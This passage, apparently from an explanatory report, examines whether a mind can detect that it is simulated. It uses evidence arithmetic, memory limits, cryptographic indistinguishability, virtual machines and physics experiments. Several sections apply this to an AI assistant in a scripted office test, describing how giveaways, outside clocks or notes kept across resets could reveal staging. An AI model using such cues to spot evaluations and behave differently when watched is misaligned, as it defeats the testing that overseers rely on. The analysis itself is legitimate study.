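∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

| Quiet steps | p = 0.001 | p unknown and uniform |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.001 |
| 5,000 | 0.007 | 0.0002 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 |
| 20,000 | 0.000000002 | 0.00005 |

The likelihood for an unknown p drops quickly at first, because most values between 0 and 1 describe a creator who intervenes often, and even a short silence makes those values unlikely. As the silence continues, the values that remain plausible get smaller, so the decline slows. After about 9,100 steps, the likelihood for an unknown p is the higher of the two. From then on, doubling the length of the silence only about halves it, and it never reaches zero. Even after 5,000 steps without an intervention, a mind that assumed this kind of creator exists should expect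 one within the next 5,000 steps with a probability of about a half.

The same arithmetic applies to a local simulation, with interventions replaced by giveaways, such as a colleague who has forgotten yesterday's meeting. Suppose one in 1,000 scripted messages contains a giveaway and no real message does. For an office assistant that reads 200 messages a day, the likelihood ratio would fall to 0.007 after 25 days without a giveaway.

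### Differences that come late

These calculations assume that an intervention is equally likely at every step. Under a different kind of hypothesis, everything is normal until step T and then changes. Before T, this hypothesis gives every observation the same probability as its rival, so the likelihood ratio stays at exactly 1. For example, 5,000 steps without an intervention are strong evidence against a creator who intervenes once in 1,000 steps on average, but they are no evidence against one who will first act at step 5,001.

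The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a version of this problem. He called a thing "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain time, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every green emerald examined before that time fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green". The Stanford Encyclopedia compares two ways of guessing when emeralds might switch from green to blue at any date, or never. Someone who expects green emeralds until a blue one appears will reach the right generalisation in every case. Someone who always expects the next emerald to be blue will never reach it if all emeralds are green.

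By the same reasoning, a mind shouldn't conclude after every quiet day that the creator will appear tomorrow. This advice is about settling on the truth eventually, and it doesn't make a late intervention improbable. To assign a probability, a mind has to spread its belief over possible dates. If it thinks an intervention is certain to come within the first million steps, and equally likely at each, then the first 5,000 steps will be quiet with probability 0.995. The mind can never directly test the belief it gives to dates beyond its horizon.

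Differences that appear late can have ordinary causes. A tester who wants to see how an assistant handles a crisis after a dull week will script the dull week first, and the assistant would find no sign of the crisis during that week.

### Resets and memory edits

A mind can accumulate evidence only if it retains it. Suppose the operators reset the office assistant after every 100 messages. If scripted messages contain one giveaway per 1,000, the probability of seeing none in a scripted session is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.90, so a session without giveaways is very weak evidence against scripting. After a hundred such sessions, the assistant still has only the evidence from the latest one. Operators who keep the logs have all 10,000 messages, and the probability of no giveaways in that many scripted messages is about 0.00005, which makes the full record close to conclusive. The assistant could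 keep a diary across resets, but only if the operators didn't alter or delete it.

A mind may also have too little memory even if nobody erases anything. Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, studied an observer who has to summarise everything so far in one of m memory states, and who updates that state after each observation. Suppose glitches occur once in 1,000 steps in an unsimulated world and twice in 1,000 steps in a simulation, and that the two hypotheses start out equally likely. An observer who could count without limit would eventually make almost no mistakes. With m states, the probability of error can never fall below

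1 / (1 + γ^((m−1)/2))

where γ is the highest likelihood ratio that a single observation can have, divided by the lowest. A glitch has a ratio of 2 and a quiet step one of about 0.999, so γ is about 2.002. With eight memory states, or three bits, the error stays at 8% or more however long the observer watches. The result allows the observer to update its memory partly at random. *Binary Hypothesis Testing With Deterministic Finite-Memory Decision Rules* shows that observers who can't do this fare much worse when the events in question are very rare or very common, and glitches would presumably be rare.

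If glitches never occurred in an unsimulated world, one bit would be enough, since it would only have to record whether there had been a glitch. Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2023) note in *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* that if a clock lets the update rule depend on the time, three states are enough to make the error as small as one likes. They consider such results absurd, because the clock stores information that nobody counts as memory. A simulated mind would have a further problem, because whoever runs the simulation also runs the clock.

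Simulators might tamper with memory deliberately. Bostrom (2003) remarks in *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?* that if an error occurred, they could edit the brain states of anyone who had noticed it, or rewind a few seconds and rerun the simulation in a way that avoided the problem. Rewinding is more thorough because it also undoes any notes and photographs of the error, which the simulators would have to deal with separately after an edit. Bostrom also suggests that they could leave out parts of people's lives and supply false memories of the missing periods.

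Tampering of this kind can make a good test useless. In the earlier example, anomalies were a hundred times as common in a glitchy simulation as in an unsimulated world. If the simulators removed 99% of them from the mind's memory, the mind would remember anomalies exactly as often as in an unsimulated world, so the likelihood ratio would be 1 whatever it remembered. The mind would still notice each glitch when it happened, but it could not accumulate evidence from them.

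Humans can only speculate about whether simulators could rewind them, but operators can already rewind an artificial mind by restoring a saved copy. Even a model that can sometimes detect tampering with its internal states would not detect the rewind, because a restored copy is in its earlier state.

### Shutdown

In *Testing the Simulation Hypothesis*, Edge writes that living in a simulation is assumed to bring the fear that someone could suddenly switch off the universe. No inhabitant could observe this happening, so claims about shutdown are harder to test than claims about intervention. Nobody inside can verify "The simulation will end some day", because nobody is left once it ends. Nobody can refute it either, because the simulation could still end later, however many steps have passed. "The simulation will end by step T" also can't be verified, but a mind that is still making observations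 after step T can refute it.

Bostrom argues that if simulating even one posthuman civilisation (one with most of the technology that physics allows) would take too much computing power, we should expect our simulators to stop the simulation when we are about to become posthuman. An established posthuman civilisation would refute this hypothesis, but ordinary history before that stage is no evidence against it.

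If a shutdown has probability s at each step, the probability that a mind is still running after n steps is (1 − s)ⁿ. This resembles the formula for quiet steps, so survival seems to count against frequent shutdowns in the same way. Suppose operators start 1,000 copies of a program in an environment with s = 0.001 and another 1,000 in one that never shuts down. At step 5,000, about 7 of the first group and all of the second are still running. A copy that knows about this arrangement and finds itself at step 5,000 should be confident that it belongs to the second group. Its survival is good evidence for this, even though it could never have observed its own shutdown. For a whole universe, nobody knows of any such population of copies, and it is less clear how much the survival of one universe should count.

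If the operators stop a simulation for a century and then continue from the same state, its inhabitants observe exactly what they would have observed without the pause, so they have no evidence that it happened.

### Spacetimes that look the same from inside

Distance limits evidence, as time and memory do, even in a universe that nobody is simulating. In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, nothing travels faster than light, so an observer can learn only about events in their past light cone, meaning those whose signals have had time to arrive. Malament's *Observationally Indistinguishable Space-times* (1977) describes a simple two-dimensional universe that expands so fast that even an observer who lives forever receives signals only from a strip of limited width. If a strip of that width were cut out and its edges glued together, space would form a closed loop. Observers in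 the loop would have the same evidence as observers in the endless universe, so none of them could ever find out which universe they live in.

Another of Malament's examples is closer to Moore's theorem. Two universes begin as endless rows of strips of two kinds, A and B. Each row contains every finite sequence of As and Bs, but the two rows as wholes are different. The later part of both universes is flat and empty, and observers there see more of the row as they grow older. At any moment they have seen only finitely many strips, in a sequence that occurs in both rows. Distinguishing the two universes would take the evidence of an entire eternal life, so no observer can ever do it.

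Malament conjectured that almost every spacetime has a different counterpart that its inhabitants could not rule out. Manchak (2009), in *Can we know the global structure of spacetime?*, proved it. The theorem covers every spacetime except those in which a single event can receive signals from the whole of spacetime, which requires a form of time travel. Manchak (2025), in *The Universe Is Unknowable From Within It*, explains the proof roughly as follows:

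1. Take a spacetime A and list events p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, whose past light cones together cover all of it.
2. Take infinitely many copies of A. In the first copy, choose a region outside the past light cone of p₁. Cut a slit there and another in the same place in the second copy, and join their edges crosswise to make a wormhole between the copies.
3. Join the second copy to the third through a region outside the past light cone of p₂, and continue in this way to make an endless chain, B. Choose the regions so that the past light cone of p₁ stays intact in the first copy, that of p₂ in the third, and so on.
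4. Every past light cone in A lies inside one of those on the list, so it also exists somewhere in B.

Unlike A, B has wormholes, but nobody in A could rule out being in B, even if every possible observer in A pooled their evidence. A traveller who comes through one of B's wormholes, however, learns that the universe is not A. Here too, observers can rule out the simpler hypothesis if they see something surprising, but no amount of uneventful observation lets them rule out the more elaborate one.

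Manchak also proved that B can satisfy any local conditions that A satisfies, so it doesn't help to assume that the laws of physics are the same everywhere. He contrasts this result with a more familiar kind of scepticism, Bertrand Russell's hypothesis that the world began five minutes ago, complete with false memories. Russell's hypothesis is of no scientific interest, whereas B is a model of a theory that physicists already use. Most simulation hypotheses are somewhere in between, since they may leave the physics of the observed world unchanged but add an outside world that this physics doesn't describe.

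Fano and Cinti (2021), in *Careful with Those Scissors, Eugene! Against the Observational Indistinguishability of Spacetimes*, object that Manchak's constructions are not physically reasonable. They argue that a spacetime can match a reasonable one locally without being reasonable itself, and they propose a further condition that the constructions do not meet. Manchak (2025) grants that the chain may be artificial, but replies that it is meant to show that even all the observations possible in a universe would not settle its global structure. He adds that observations cannot justify a global condition that rules the chain out.

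Both sides may be right. It seems sensible to dismiss an endless chain of universes joined by wormholes, but doing so depends on a judgement about which universes are plausible, and no observation made inside A supports that judgement. A mind needs the same kind of judgement to dismiss a creator who will intervene one step after the mind's horizon ends.

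## Computational limits of the observer and the simulator

A horizon limits how much evidence a mind can gather. A mind with enough evidence to settle a question can still lack the computing power to work out what the evidence implies. Simulators also have limited computing power, but this can make a simulation easier to detect, because a weak simulator has to take shortcuts that may leave traces in what the inhabitants observe. Inhabitants with too little computing power may still miss those traces.

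### Computational indistinguishability

Cryptographers have a precise way of describing what a weak observer misses. Let X and Y be two sources of data, and let A be a distinguisher, a procedure that examines a sample and outputs 1 or 0. The advantage of A is

| P(A outputs 1 on a sample from X) − P(A outputs 1 on a sample from Y) |

Suppose A outputs 1 for 51% of samples from X and 50% of samples from Y, an advantage of 0.01. If a fair coin toss picks the source, and we guess X when A outputs 1 and Y otherwise, we are right 50.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A is often a formal algorithm, but it could also be a language model that reads logs and guesses which came from a simulation.

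Two different sources are computationally indistinguishable if every realistic distinguisher has a negligible advantage. A distinguisher is realistic if its running time is at most a polynomial in n, the size of the problem. Its advantage is negligible if, for every polynomial p, the advantage is below 1/p(n) once n is large enough. *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (2026) uses a weaker condition, which only has to hold for infinitely many n. Neither version guarantees anything about one particular n, so engineers also estimate how many steps it would take to tell the sources apart at the size they use.

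Observational equivalence is a much stronger condition, because it gives every distinguisher, however powerful, an advantage of exactly zero. Computational indistinguishability allows the likelihood ratio to be far from 1, provided that no realistic observer can calculate it. It also requires the advantage to be extremely small, because an observer can combine small advantages over many samples. With an advantage of 0.01, about 40,000 independent samples from one source would let A identify the source correctly 98% of the time. With an advantage of 2^−100, A would need roughly 2^200 samples.

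### A million bits from a short seed

A pseudorandom generator is a fixed procedure that stretches a short random seed into a long stream that observers with realistic computing power can't distinguish from a random one. Simulators could use one to decide coin tosses, radioactive decays or how long a colleague takes to reply, and could rerun the same events later by storing only the seed.

Suppose a generator expands a 256-bit seed into a stream of a million bits. There are 2^1,000,000 possible streams, but the generator can produce at most 2^256 of them, one for each seed. An observer with unlimited computing power could list all the generator's possible outputs and check whether the stream it saw is among them. If it is, the stream's probability is at least 2^−256 if the generator produced it and 2^−1,000,000 if it is truly random, so the likelihood ratio is at least 2^999,744 in favour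 of the generator.

This observer needs far fewer than a million bits. After 300, the chance that a truly random stream would match the output of any seed is at most 2^−44, or about one in 18 trillion. A realistic observer with the same bits would have to search about 10^77 seeds, which would take nearly 4 × 10^51 years at a billion billion seeds per second. A longer stream wouldn't shorten the search, because the number of seeds stays the same.

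A realistic observer could pick the right seed by luck and would then have overwhelming evidence for the generator. So a negligible advantage means that informative test results almost never happen, not that they are impossible.

Failing to find a seed also doesn't show that a stream is truly random. Wolpert points out that events may look random even though a short program generates them. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that nobody can prove, for any particular sequence, that its shortest program is longer than a certain fairly small limit. A mind might therefore prove one day that a short program produces its world's apparent randomness, but it could never prove that no such program exists.

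A generator can also protect a simulation whose inhabitants ask questions and run experiments. Suppose the office script would be a perfect imitation if it had truly random bits, and its operators give it pseudorandom ones instead. The assistant can't tell, for the following reason:

1. Suppose the assistant could tell the two versions of the script apart with a noticeable advantage.
2. Build a distinguisher that takes a string of bits, supplies them to the script as its random choices, runs the script and the assistant together, and outputs the assistant's verdict.
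3. This distinguisher is as good at recognising pseudorandom bits as the assistant is at recognising the script that uses them.
4. If the script and the assistant both run in a realistic time, so does the distinguisher, which contradicts the assumption that the generator is secure.

The argument covers anything the assistant might do, as long as it doesn't know the seed. But it assumes that the script is otherwise perfect, and a mistake such as a colleague forgetting yesterday's meeting would reveal the simulation just as much as before.

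### Unproved assumptions

Nobody has proved that a secure generator exists. Anyone can check a proposed seed quickly by running the generator on it. If P = NP, which roughly means that every problem with quickly checkable solutions is also quick to solve, then an observer could find the seed quickly too. A proof that secure generators exist would therefore prove that P ≠ NP, which *Self-Reference and Relative Incompleteness* (2026) describes as a long-standing challenge. Current methods are far from such a proof. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) notes that nobody has even found a function in NP that provably needs circuits whose size grows faster than in proportion to the input length.

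Generators therefore depend on the assumption that particular problems are hard. *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* (2026) uses a construction that turns any function too hard for circuits of a certain size into a generator that fools smaller circuits. A simulator using it would need more computing power than the observer, because it must compute a function that the observer can't. Cryptographic generators, if they exist, are better for a weak simulator, because running one takes a fixed polynomial amount of work and fools observers who can do any polynomial amount, including far more than the simulator does.

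In October 2026 several well-known hardness assumptions turned out to be false. One was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns formulas built from n true-or-false variables in a standard form called 3SAT. The hypothesis was that deciding whether some assignment makes the formula true takes a time exponential in n. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, describe algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic that need only

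2^O(n log log n / √log n)

steps. The improvement is slight. With logarithms to base 2 and the hidden constant set to 1, the exponent drops below n only when n exceeds 65,536, and it is still 0.75n when n is 2^64. Brunner and colleagues think an older, weaker hypothesis remains plausible, under which no algorithm can reduce the exponent to n^(1−ε) for any fixed ε above zero.

These algorithms don't break pseudorandom generators, which would remain secure even if attacks on them took somewhat less than exponential time. But computer scientists had derived hundreds of results from the Exponential Time Hypothesis since 1999, so long and successful use of an assumption is limited evidence that it is true. This also weakens the claim that no realistic mind could recognise its world's randomness as pseudorandom.

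### An encrypted world

Computational limits can also prevent simulators from understanding their own simulation. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it, and the decrypted result is the same as if the computer had used the original data. In Wolpert's example, the encrypted data includes the program for an entire universe. If the simulators lost the decryption key, their computer's states would look like noise to them, even though the simulation was still accurate.

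The encryption makes no difference to the inhabitants, whether or not any computational problems are assumed to be hard. That assumption matters only for the people outside, who could in principle recover the history without the key by using an enormous amount of computation. Wolpert's further suggestion that our actual laws of physics might be pure noise goes too far, because the encrypted states look like noise only to someone without the key and still encode a lawful history.

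Encryption also prevents simulators without the key from seeing what the inhabitants are looking at, so they can't add detail there or edit the memory of someone who has noticed a mistake. Nor can the computer save work when nobody is looking, because it can't detect that either.

Results published in November 2026 affect some of the encryption that such a simulation might use. Homomorphic schemes typically rely on learning with errors (LWE), the problem of recovering a secret from many equations that each contain a small random error. LWE is related to lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The faster schemes use Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, versions of the problem whose lattices have additional algebraic structure. An unreleased Anthropic model found a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure.

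*Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the independent Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), gives the running time as n^O(log n) when the rank, or number of structured components, is fixed. Here n is the degree, which measures the size of each component. This running time grows much more slowly than an exponential. However, Tsai's *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who stresses that the time also grows exponentially with a power of the rank, so the effect on encryption may depend on whether anyone can improve how the time scales with rank.

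According to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers*, Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks the attack affects the efficient homomorphic encryption schemes BFV and CKKS but not GSW, a very inefficient one that uses plain LWE. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Anthropic's other papers increased its confidence in unstructured lattices.

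None of this makes encrypted computations readable today. CIRG says the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against the smallest versions of two US encryption standards. Those standards and a related one use degrees of 256 to 1,024, which *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) describes as much too small for the attack to help. Homomorphic schemes often use degrees in the thousands or tens of thousands, where the attack should compare better with older methods, but CIRG's estimate doesn't cover them. CIRG also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that use the new algorithms for 3SAT and don't need a quantum computer.

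A simulator who wanted to keep a world private for centuries would therefore have some reason to choose plain LWE, even though it is slower. Breaking the encryption would let outsiders read the history of the simulated world, but it wouldn't change what happened in it.

### Rice's theorem

Some questions about simulations have no general method of solution, regardless of computing power. Rice's theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, not how it does so. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

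Wolpert applies the theorem to programs that compute how a universe changes over time. Let V be a particular universe, and consider the property of computing a universe that V can simulate. The argument is as follows:

1. Suppose some algorithm could decide whether any given program has this property.
2. Choose a program G that has it. For any program P, write a new program Q that first runs P, ignores the result, and then does what G does.
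3. If P eventually halts, Q computes the same universe as G and has the property. If P never halts, Q never computes anything and lacks it.
4. The algorithm's answer about Q would therefore reveal whether P halts. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every P.

Wolpert uses the theorem to show that no algorithm can decide, for every universe, whether that universe can simulate itself, or whether it can do so accurately up to a certain time and no further. These results apply to universes where both the computer and its environment have infinitely many possible states. In a universe with finitely many possible states, someone outside it with enough time could determine whether a process ever halts by running it until it halted or a state repeated.

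Wolpert also imagines that we live in a universe that is simulating itself, but accurately only up to some future date. Two versions of us with identical pasts would diverge after that date. According to Wolpert, the impossibility results show that we can never be sure this isn't the case.

That conclusion doesn't follow from undecidability alone. Undecidability means only that no single method can answer the question for every universe. The question may still be answerable for a particular universe, and Wolpert's own self-simulation theorem answers it for every universe that meets the theorem's conditions.

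Undecidability implies that any proof system that never proves anything false must leave some cases open. If it settled them all, a computer could search through the proofs one by one until it found the answer, and that search would be the algorithm that Rice's theorem rules out. The theorem doesn't imply that our universe is one of the open cases. We may still be unable to answer the question about our universe, but that would be because we have only a finite history of observations and don't have the program.

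Prediction has a similar limit. Svozil, in *Physical Unknowables*, argues that if a deterministic world can contain a universal computer, no general method can predict its future, because such a method would have to determine whether any program running on that computer will halt. So events that nobody can predict are not evidence against a simulation. Simulators also have no general way to work out in advance whether anyone will ever look behind a certain door, so they need a plan for filling the room behind it before they leave it empty.

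### Rendering on demand

The usual proposal is to render on demand, computing a detail only when someone is about to observe it. Bostrom suggests that simulators could leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, store distant astronomical objects in highly compressed form, and fill in microscopic details as needed. An electron microscope image would have to look unsuspicious, but the observer usually couldn't check whether it was consistent with the unobserved parts of the microscopic world.

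Simulators can wait to generate details until someone looks, and the inhabitants can't detect the delay if each detail appears with the probability it would have had in the unsimulated world, given everything they have observed and done so far. Getting those probabilities right is difficult because a new detail has to agree with what everyone has already seen, and the simulators have to remember it in case someone looks again. For example, if a script for a simulated office blames a late report on a broken printer, the printer can't be working when another colleague mentions it an hour earlier.

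Filling in the past can also be much harder than computing events in order. Suppose that people in a simulated world record a million-bit stream from a sealed device, then open the device a year later to read its 256-bit seed. Simulators who generated the stream from a seed can easily show them that seed. Simulators who made up the stream as they went along now need a seed that would have produced it, and almost certainly there isn't one. Even if there were, finding it would require the same search that is infeasible for a realistic observer. A weak simulator that relies on this difficulty to hide its pseudorandomness is therefore limited in what it can leave until later.

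The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder has criticised Bostrom for taking rendering on demand for granted. *Constraints, observations, and experiments on the simulation hypothesis* (Neukart, Indset and colleagues, 2022) reports that she asks what algorithm could identify conscious beings and their intentions, and then quickly supply the missing information without a visible inconsistency. She adds that one can't generally ignore small-scale processes and still get the large-scale ones right. Climate models, for example, can't compute processes smaller than tens of kilometres and have to approximate them. Climate scientists get these approximations about right only because they can check them against observations.

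This is a strong objection to the assumption that a convincing universe would take little computation to simulate, although it doesn't show that simulating one is impossible. Simulators copying a world they had already observed could check their approximations in the same way. The objection has much less force against local simulations. The operators of the scripted office don't need to identify anyone's intentions, because the assistant can see only what reaches it as input, but they still have to keep the colleagues' stories consistent with each other.

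### Approximation and slowed time

A simulator can save work by approximating, for example by rounding numbers or dividing space into a grid. The inhabitants might not recognize the resulting errors. Rounding might completely change next month's weather, but they have no unrounded weather to compare it with. They could have evidence of the rounding only if it changed how often different kinds of weather occurred or made the laws of physics less regular.

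It also matters whether the simulators are copying anything. If they invented the world, its approximate laws are its actual laws, and the inhabitants have no reason to expect more exact ones unless a rival hypothesis predicts them. The office assistant is better placed because it can compare the script with what it knows about real offices.

A simulator with a slow computer can also just run it for longer. Wolpert considers the ratio between the time that passes in a simulated universe and the time the outside computer needs to calculate it, and notes that this ratio may vary during the simulation. If the simulated world receives no information from outside, its inhabitants can't notice a slowdown or a pause, because their clocks and thoughts slow down or stop too. Extra time doesn't make up for a lack of memory, though. A simulator that runs out of memory has to drop some details, and the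 inhabitants might notice that.

### Virtual machines

Slowness is harder to hide if the inhabitants can see a clock outside the simulation. Computer engineers have the same problem with virtual machines, which are simulated computers that run on real ones. Gerald Popek and Robert Goldberg gave a standard definition in *Formal Requirements for Virtualizable Third Generation Architectures* (1974). A virtual machine must run programs with little loss of speed, and the software that creates it, the monitor, must keep complete control of resources such as memory. Programs must also behave exactly as they would on the real machine, except for differences due to timing or the availability of resources.

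These exceptions are necessary because the monitor itself uses time and memory. When a program tries to change something that the monitor controls, the monitor takes over, imitates the effect and then lets the program continue. A program whose result depends only on its input will give the same result despite the interruptions, but one that depends on how long an operation takes or how much memory is free may behave differently.

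In this report's terms, a virtual machine is observationally equivalent to the real machine for any program whose history contains no information about timing or resources. Adding that information may break the equivalence. The monitor can partly prevent this by giving the program a false clock that stops while the monitor runs, but this works only if everything the program interacts with uses the same clock.

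In a global simulation, everything the inhabitants interact with is inside the simulation, so it can all run on the simulators' clock. A local simulation may be connected to the larger world. If the assistant exchanges messages only with the script, its operators can control every clock reading it sees. But they don't control the clocks of a live website or a real colleague. Once the assistant has access to either, the operators can no longer adjust its clock to hide that the script took ten minutes to write a reply that should have taken one.

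Signs of a virtual machine don't show that an assistant's office is staged, because companies routinely run ordinary software on virtual machines, and an assistant with real colleagues may well be running on one too. If virtual machines are equally common in real and staged offices, discovering one has a likelihood ratio of 1. Popek and Goldberg's definition also covers only the machine's behaviour, so a virtual machine that meets it perfectly can still receive unconvincing messages.

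## Physical tests and claimed disproofs

Some physicists have proposed searching the universe as a whole for signs of limited resources, like those that can reveal a virtual machine. Others argue that no simulator could have enough resources to run our universe, or that no computation could produce it. These proposals and arguments concern global simulations, and they are relevant to any mind that does science, human or artificial. They all require auxiliary assumptions about the simulator, because the claim that a computation produces the universe does not alone imply anything specific about photons or cosmic rays.

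### A cubic lattice

Physicists already simulate very small pieces of space. To calculate the effects of the strong nuclear force, they replace continuous space and time with a grid, or lattice, of points. In 2012 these simulated regions were a few femtometres across (a femtometre is 10⁻¹⁵ metres, roughly the size of a proton), and the points were about 0.1 femtometres apart. Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012), in *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, asked what the inhabitants of a much larger simulation of this kind might observe. They assumed that the simulators use a rigid cubic lattice and that our universe is an early simulation, which uses the method that needs the least computation and leaves out the corrections that physicists now often add.

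On a lattice, a particle's energy depends on the direction in which it moves. If b is the lattice spacing and k₁, k₂ and k₃ are the components of a massless particle's momentum along the three axes, its energy E satisfies

sinh²(bE/2) = sin²(bk₁/2) + sin²(bk₂/2) + sin²(bk₃/2)

in units where the speed of light and the reduced Planck constant are 1. When the momentum is small compared with 1/b, each function is almost equal to its argument. The equation then reduces to the usual rule that energy equals momentum, whatever the direction. At high momentum, direction matters. The maximum energy is about 1.76/b along an axis and 2.63/b along the diagonal of a cube.

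Particle accelerators are much too weak to reveal a fine lattice. If 1/b were 10¹¹ GeV, a proton at the Large Hadron Collider, with an energy of about 7,000 GeV, would depart from the usual rule by less than one part in 10¹⁵. The most energetic cosmic rays come much closer to 10¹¹ GeV. Few arrive with energies above a certain cutoff, probably because such particles lose energy when they collide with the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe. Beane and colleagues put this cutoff at about 6 × 10¹¹ GeV, though the usual figure is about 5 × 10¹⁰ GeV.

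A coarse lattice would have capped cosmic rays at lower energies than those observed. Beane and colleagues therefore conclude that 1/b is at least about 10¹¹ GeV, so the spacing b is at most about 10⁻¹² fm. Using the more common figure for the cutoff would change the bound by only a factor of about two. Their other bounds on 1/b are much weaker: about 4 × 10⁷ GeV from measurements of the muon's magnetism, and 4 × 10⁸ GeV from comparing two determinations of the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism.

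If the lattice spacing is close to the cosmic-ray limit, the directions of the highest-energy rays should show the symmetry of a cube. If the spacing is much smaller, the microwave background removes these rays before the lattice can noticeably affect them. The limit comes from the cutoff in cosmic-ray energies, not from a search for the cubic pattern.

Finding the pattern would be strong evidence for a lattice. A background field with a single preferred direction could also make physics depend on direction, but it wouldn't naturally produce the three perpendicular axes of a cube. It is less clear that the pattern would be evidence for a simulator, since an unsimulated universe might also be made of discrete points. Beane and colleagues note that theories with a physical lattice must usually be adjusted very precisely to agree with relativity, while the symmetry of the lattices used in simulations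 avoids this problem. But an unsimulated lattice could have the same symmetry, so this is at most a modest reason to prefer the simulation.

Failing to find the pattern would rule out only some lattices. Suppose a mind thought the lattice spacing was equally likely to fall within any of the 19 powers of ten between 0.1 fm and the Planck length, about 10⁻²⁰ fm. The existing bound excludes 11 of them, so the likelihood ratio for such a lattice against continuous space is 8/19, or about 0.42. Beane and colleagues also think that all but the earliest simulations would probably include corrections, which would hide many of the effects they studied. They add that simulators with finite resources must use some non-zero spacing, so discovery always remains possible in principle. But no failed search could refute the claim that space is a lattice, because the spacing could be smaller than the search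 can detect.

The bound does suggest that a uniform lattice would require a great deal of computation. According to Beane and colleagues, the computation needed to simulate a given volume rises roughly as 1/b⁶. Reducing the spacing b from 0.1 fm to 10⁻¹² fm would therefore multiply it by 10⁶⁶. Simulators could avoid most of this computation by using a fine grid only where they needed one, but then the assumption of a rigid lattice would no longer hold.

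Hossenfelder goes further. According to Neukart and colleagues, she argues that physicists have looked for signs of step-by-step laws and found none, and that algorithms for reproducing the laws of nature usually conflict with the symmetries of relativity. This is a good reason to doubt that a convincing simulation is easy to write, but the cosmic-ray bound shows that such a conflict could be too small to have been noticed.

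Measuring cosmic rays is worthwhile even for someone who thinks a simulation is very unlikely. *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, quotes a rule that searches for civilisations should give interesting results even if they find none. The lattice test meets this standard because its limits also constrain theories in which space is discrete for reasons unrelated to a simulator.

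### Quantum experiments on rendering

*On testing the simulation theory* (Campbell, Owhadi and colleagues, 2017) proposes experiments to detect a simulator that renders on demand. They are variations on the double-slit experiment, in which photons pass through two slits and hit a screen, gradually building up a pattern of light and dark stripes. If a detector determines which slit each photon went through, the stripes disappear.

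The proposal assumes that the simulator has finite resources and renders reality only when information becomes available to a conscious observer, whom the paper calls a player. Because detectors are part of the simulation and not players, Campbell and colleagues infer that a detector alone should not remove the stripes. In their view, the stripes depend on whether a record of the photons' paths is available when someone observes the pattern.

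Standard quantum mechanics instead attributes the loss of the stripes to entanglement. Once the photon interacts with the detector, the two no longer have independent quantum states, and the stripes disappear whether or not anyone reads the detector. Physics World's *Einstein's recoiling slit experiment realized at the quantum limit* quotes the physicist Jian-Wei Pan describing entanglement as the deeper reason for the loss of interference in an experiment with a movable slit. Reed College's *Quantum Eraser with Polarization Entangled Photons* reports that stripes vanish when a measurement on a photon's entangled partner could reveal the photon's path.

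In the simplest proposed test, the detectors are on but their cables are unplugged, so nothing records the paths. In another, the experimenter saves the paths on one USB drive and the screen hits on a second, repeats this many times, and destroys a random half of the path drives before looking at any of the screen data. The two theories make these predictions:

| Experiment | Standard quantum mechanics | Rendering for players |
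|---|---|---|
| Detectors on, paths not recorded | no stripes | stripes |
| Path drive destroyed before anyone looks | no stripes | stripes |
| Path drive kept | no stripes | no stripes |

These are real tests because the predictions differ. If the stripes appeared only where someone had later destroyed the path drive, physicists would have to revise quantum mechanics. Even that would not show that the universe is a simulation. Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that their view supports the older proposal, associated with John von Neumann and Eugene Wigner, that consciousness completes a quantum measurement. If that proposal predicts the stripes equally well, the result would favour both it and the simulation hypothesis over standard physics, but would not help decide between them.

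A result without stripes would count against this rendering rule, but not against simulators who render when a detector fires or who calculate what standard quantum mechanics predicts.

A third proposal uses pairs of entangled photons. One photon hits the screen at position x. Its partner then reaches a device that randomly either records which slit the pair came from or erases that information. Campbell and colleagues calculate that, if their hypothesis is right, the position of the hit predicts what the device will do:

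P(recorded | x) = 1 / (1 + 2 cos²(πx/a))

where a is the distance between neighbouring bright stripes. The probability would be 1 in the middle of a dark stripe and 1/3 in the middle of a bright one. A computer could therefore partly predict a supposedly random event before it happened.

The calculation treats all the erased cases as one striped pattern. In standard quantum mechanics they form two patterns, one for each detector that can register an erased partner. The bright stripes of one fall on the dark stripes of the other. Their intensities are proportional to cos²(πx/a) and sin²(πx/a), which add to a constant. The erased photons as a whole therefore show no stripes, and the probability of recording is 1/2 at every x. Researchers see the stripes only after sorting the hits by which detector the partner reached.

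The same point undermines the most elaborate proposal, in which an experimenter sees where each photon hits the screen before deciding whether to record its path. Campbell and colleagues prove that the pattern can't depend on this later decision. If it did, recorded photons would follow the smooth pattern and the others the striped one. The experimenter could choose a region of the screen where hits are more common under the striped pattern, and record the path only when a photon landed there. The probabilities of landing inside and outside the region would come from different patterns and add up to less than 1, which is impossible.

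Campbell and colleagues expect no stripes in this experiment, whatever the experimenter decides. Standard quantum mechanics also predicts no stripes in the unsorted hits, so that result has a likelihood ratio of 1. The predictions differ only in the comparison case, where the experimenter erases the path information before looking. Campbell and colleagues expect stripes there and say their absence would be a discontinuity in the rendering of reality. They say the experiment is likely to succeed because every possible outcome would expose either a discontinuity or a paradox. But an experiment can't provide evidence for a hypothesis if every outcome would be counted as support.

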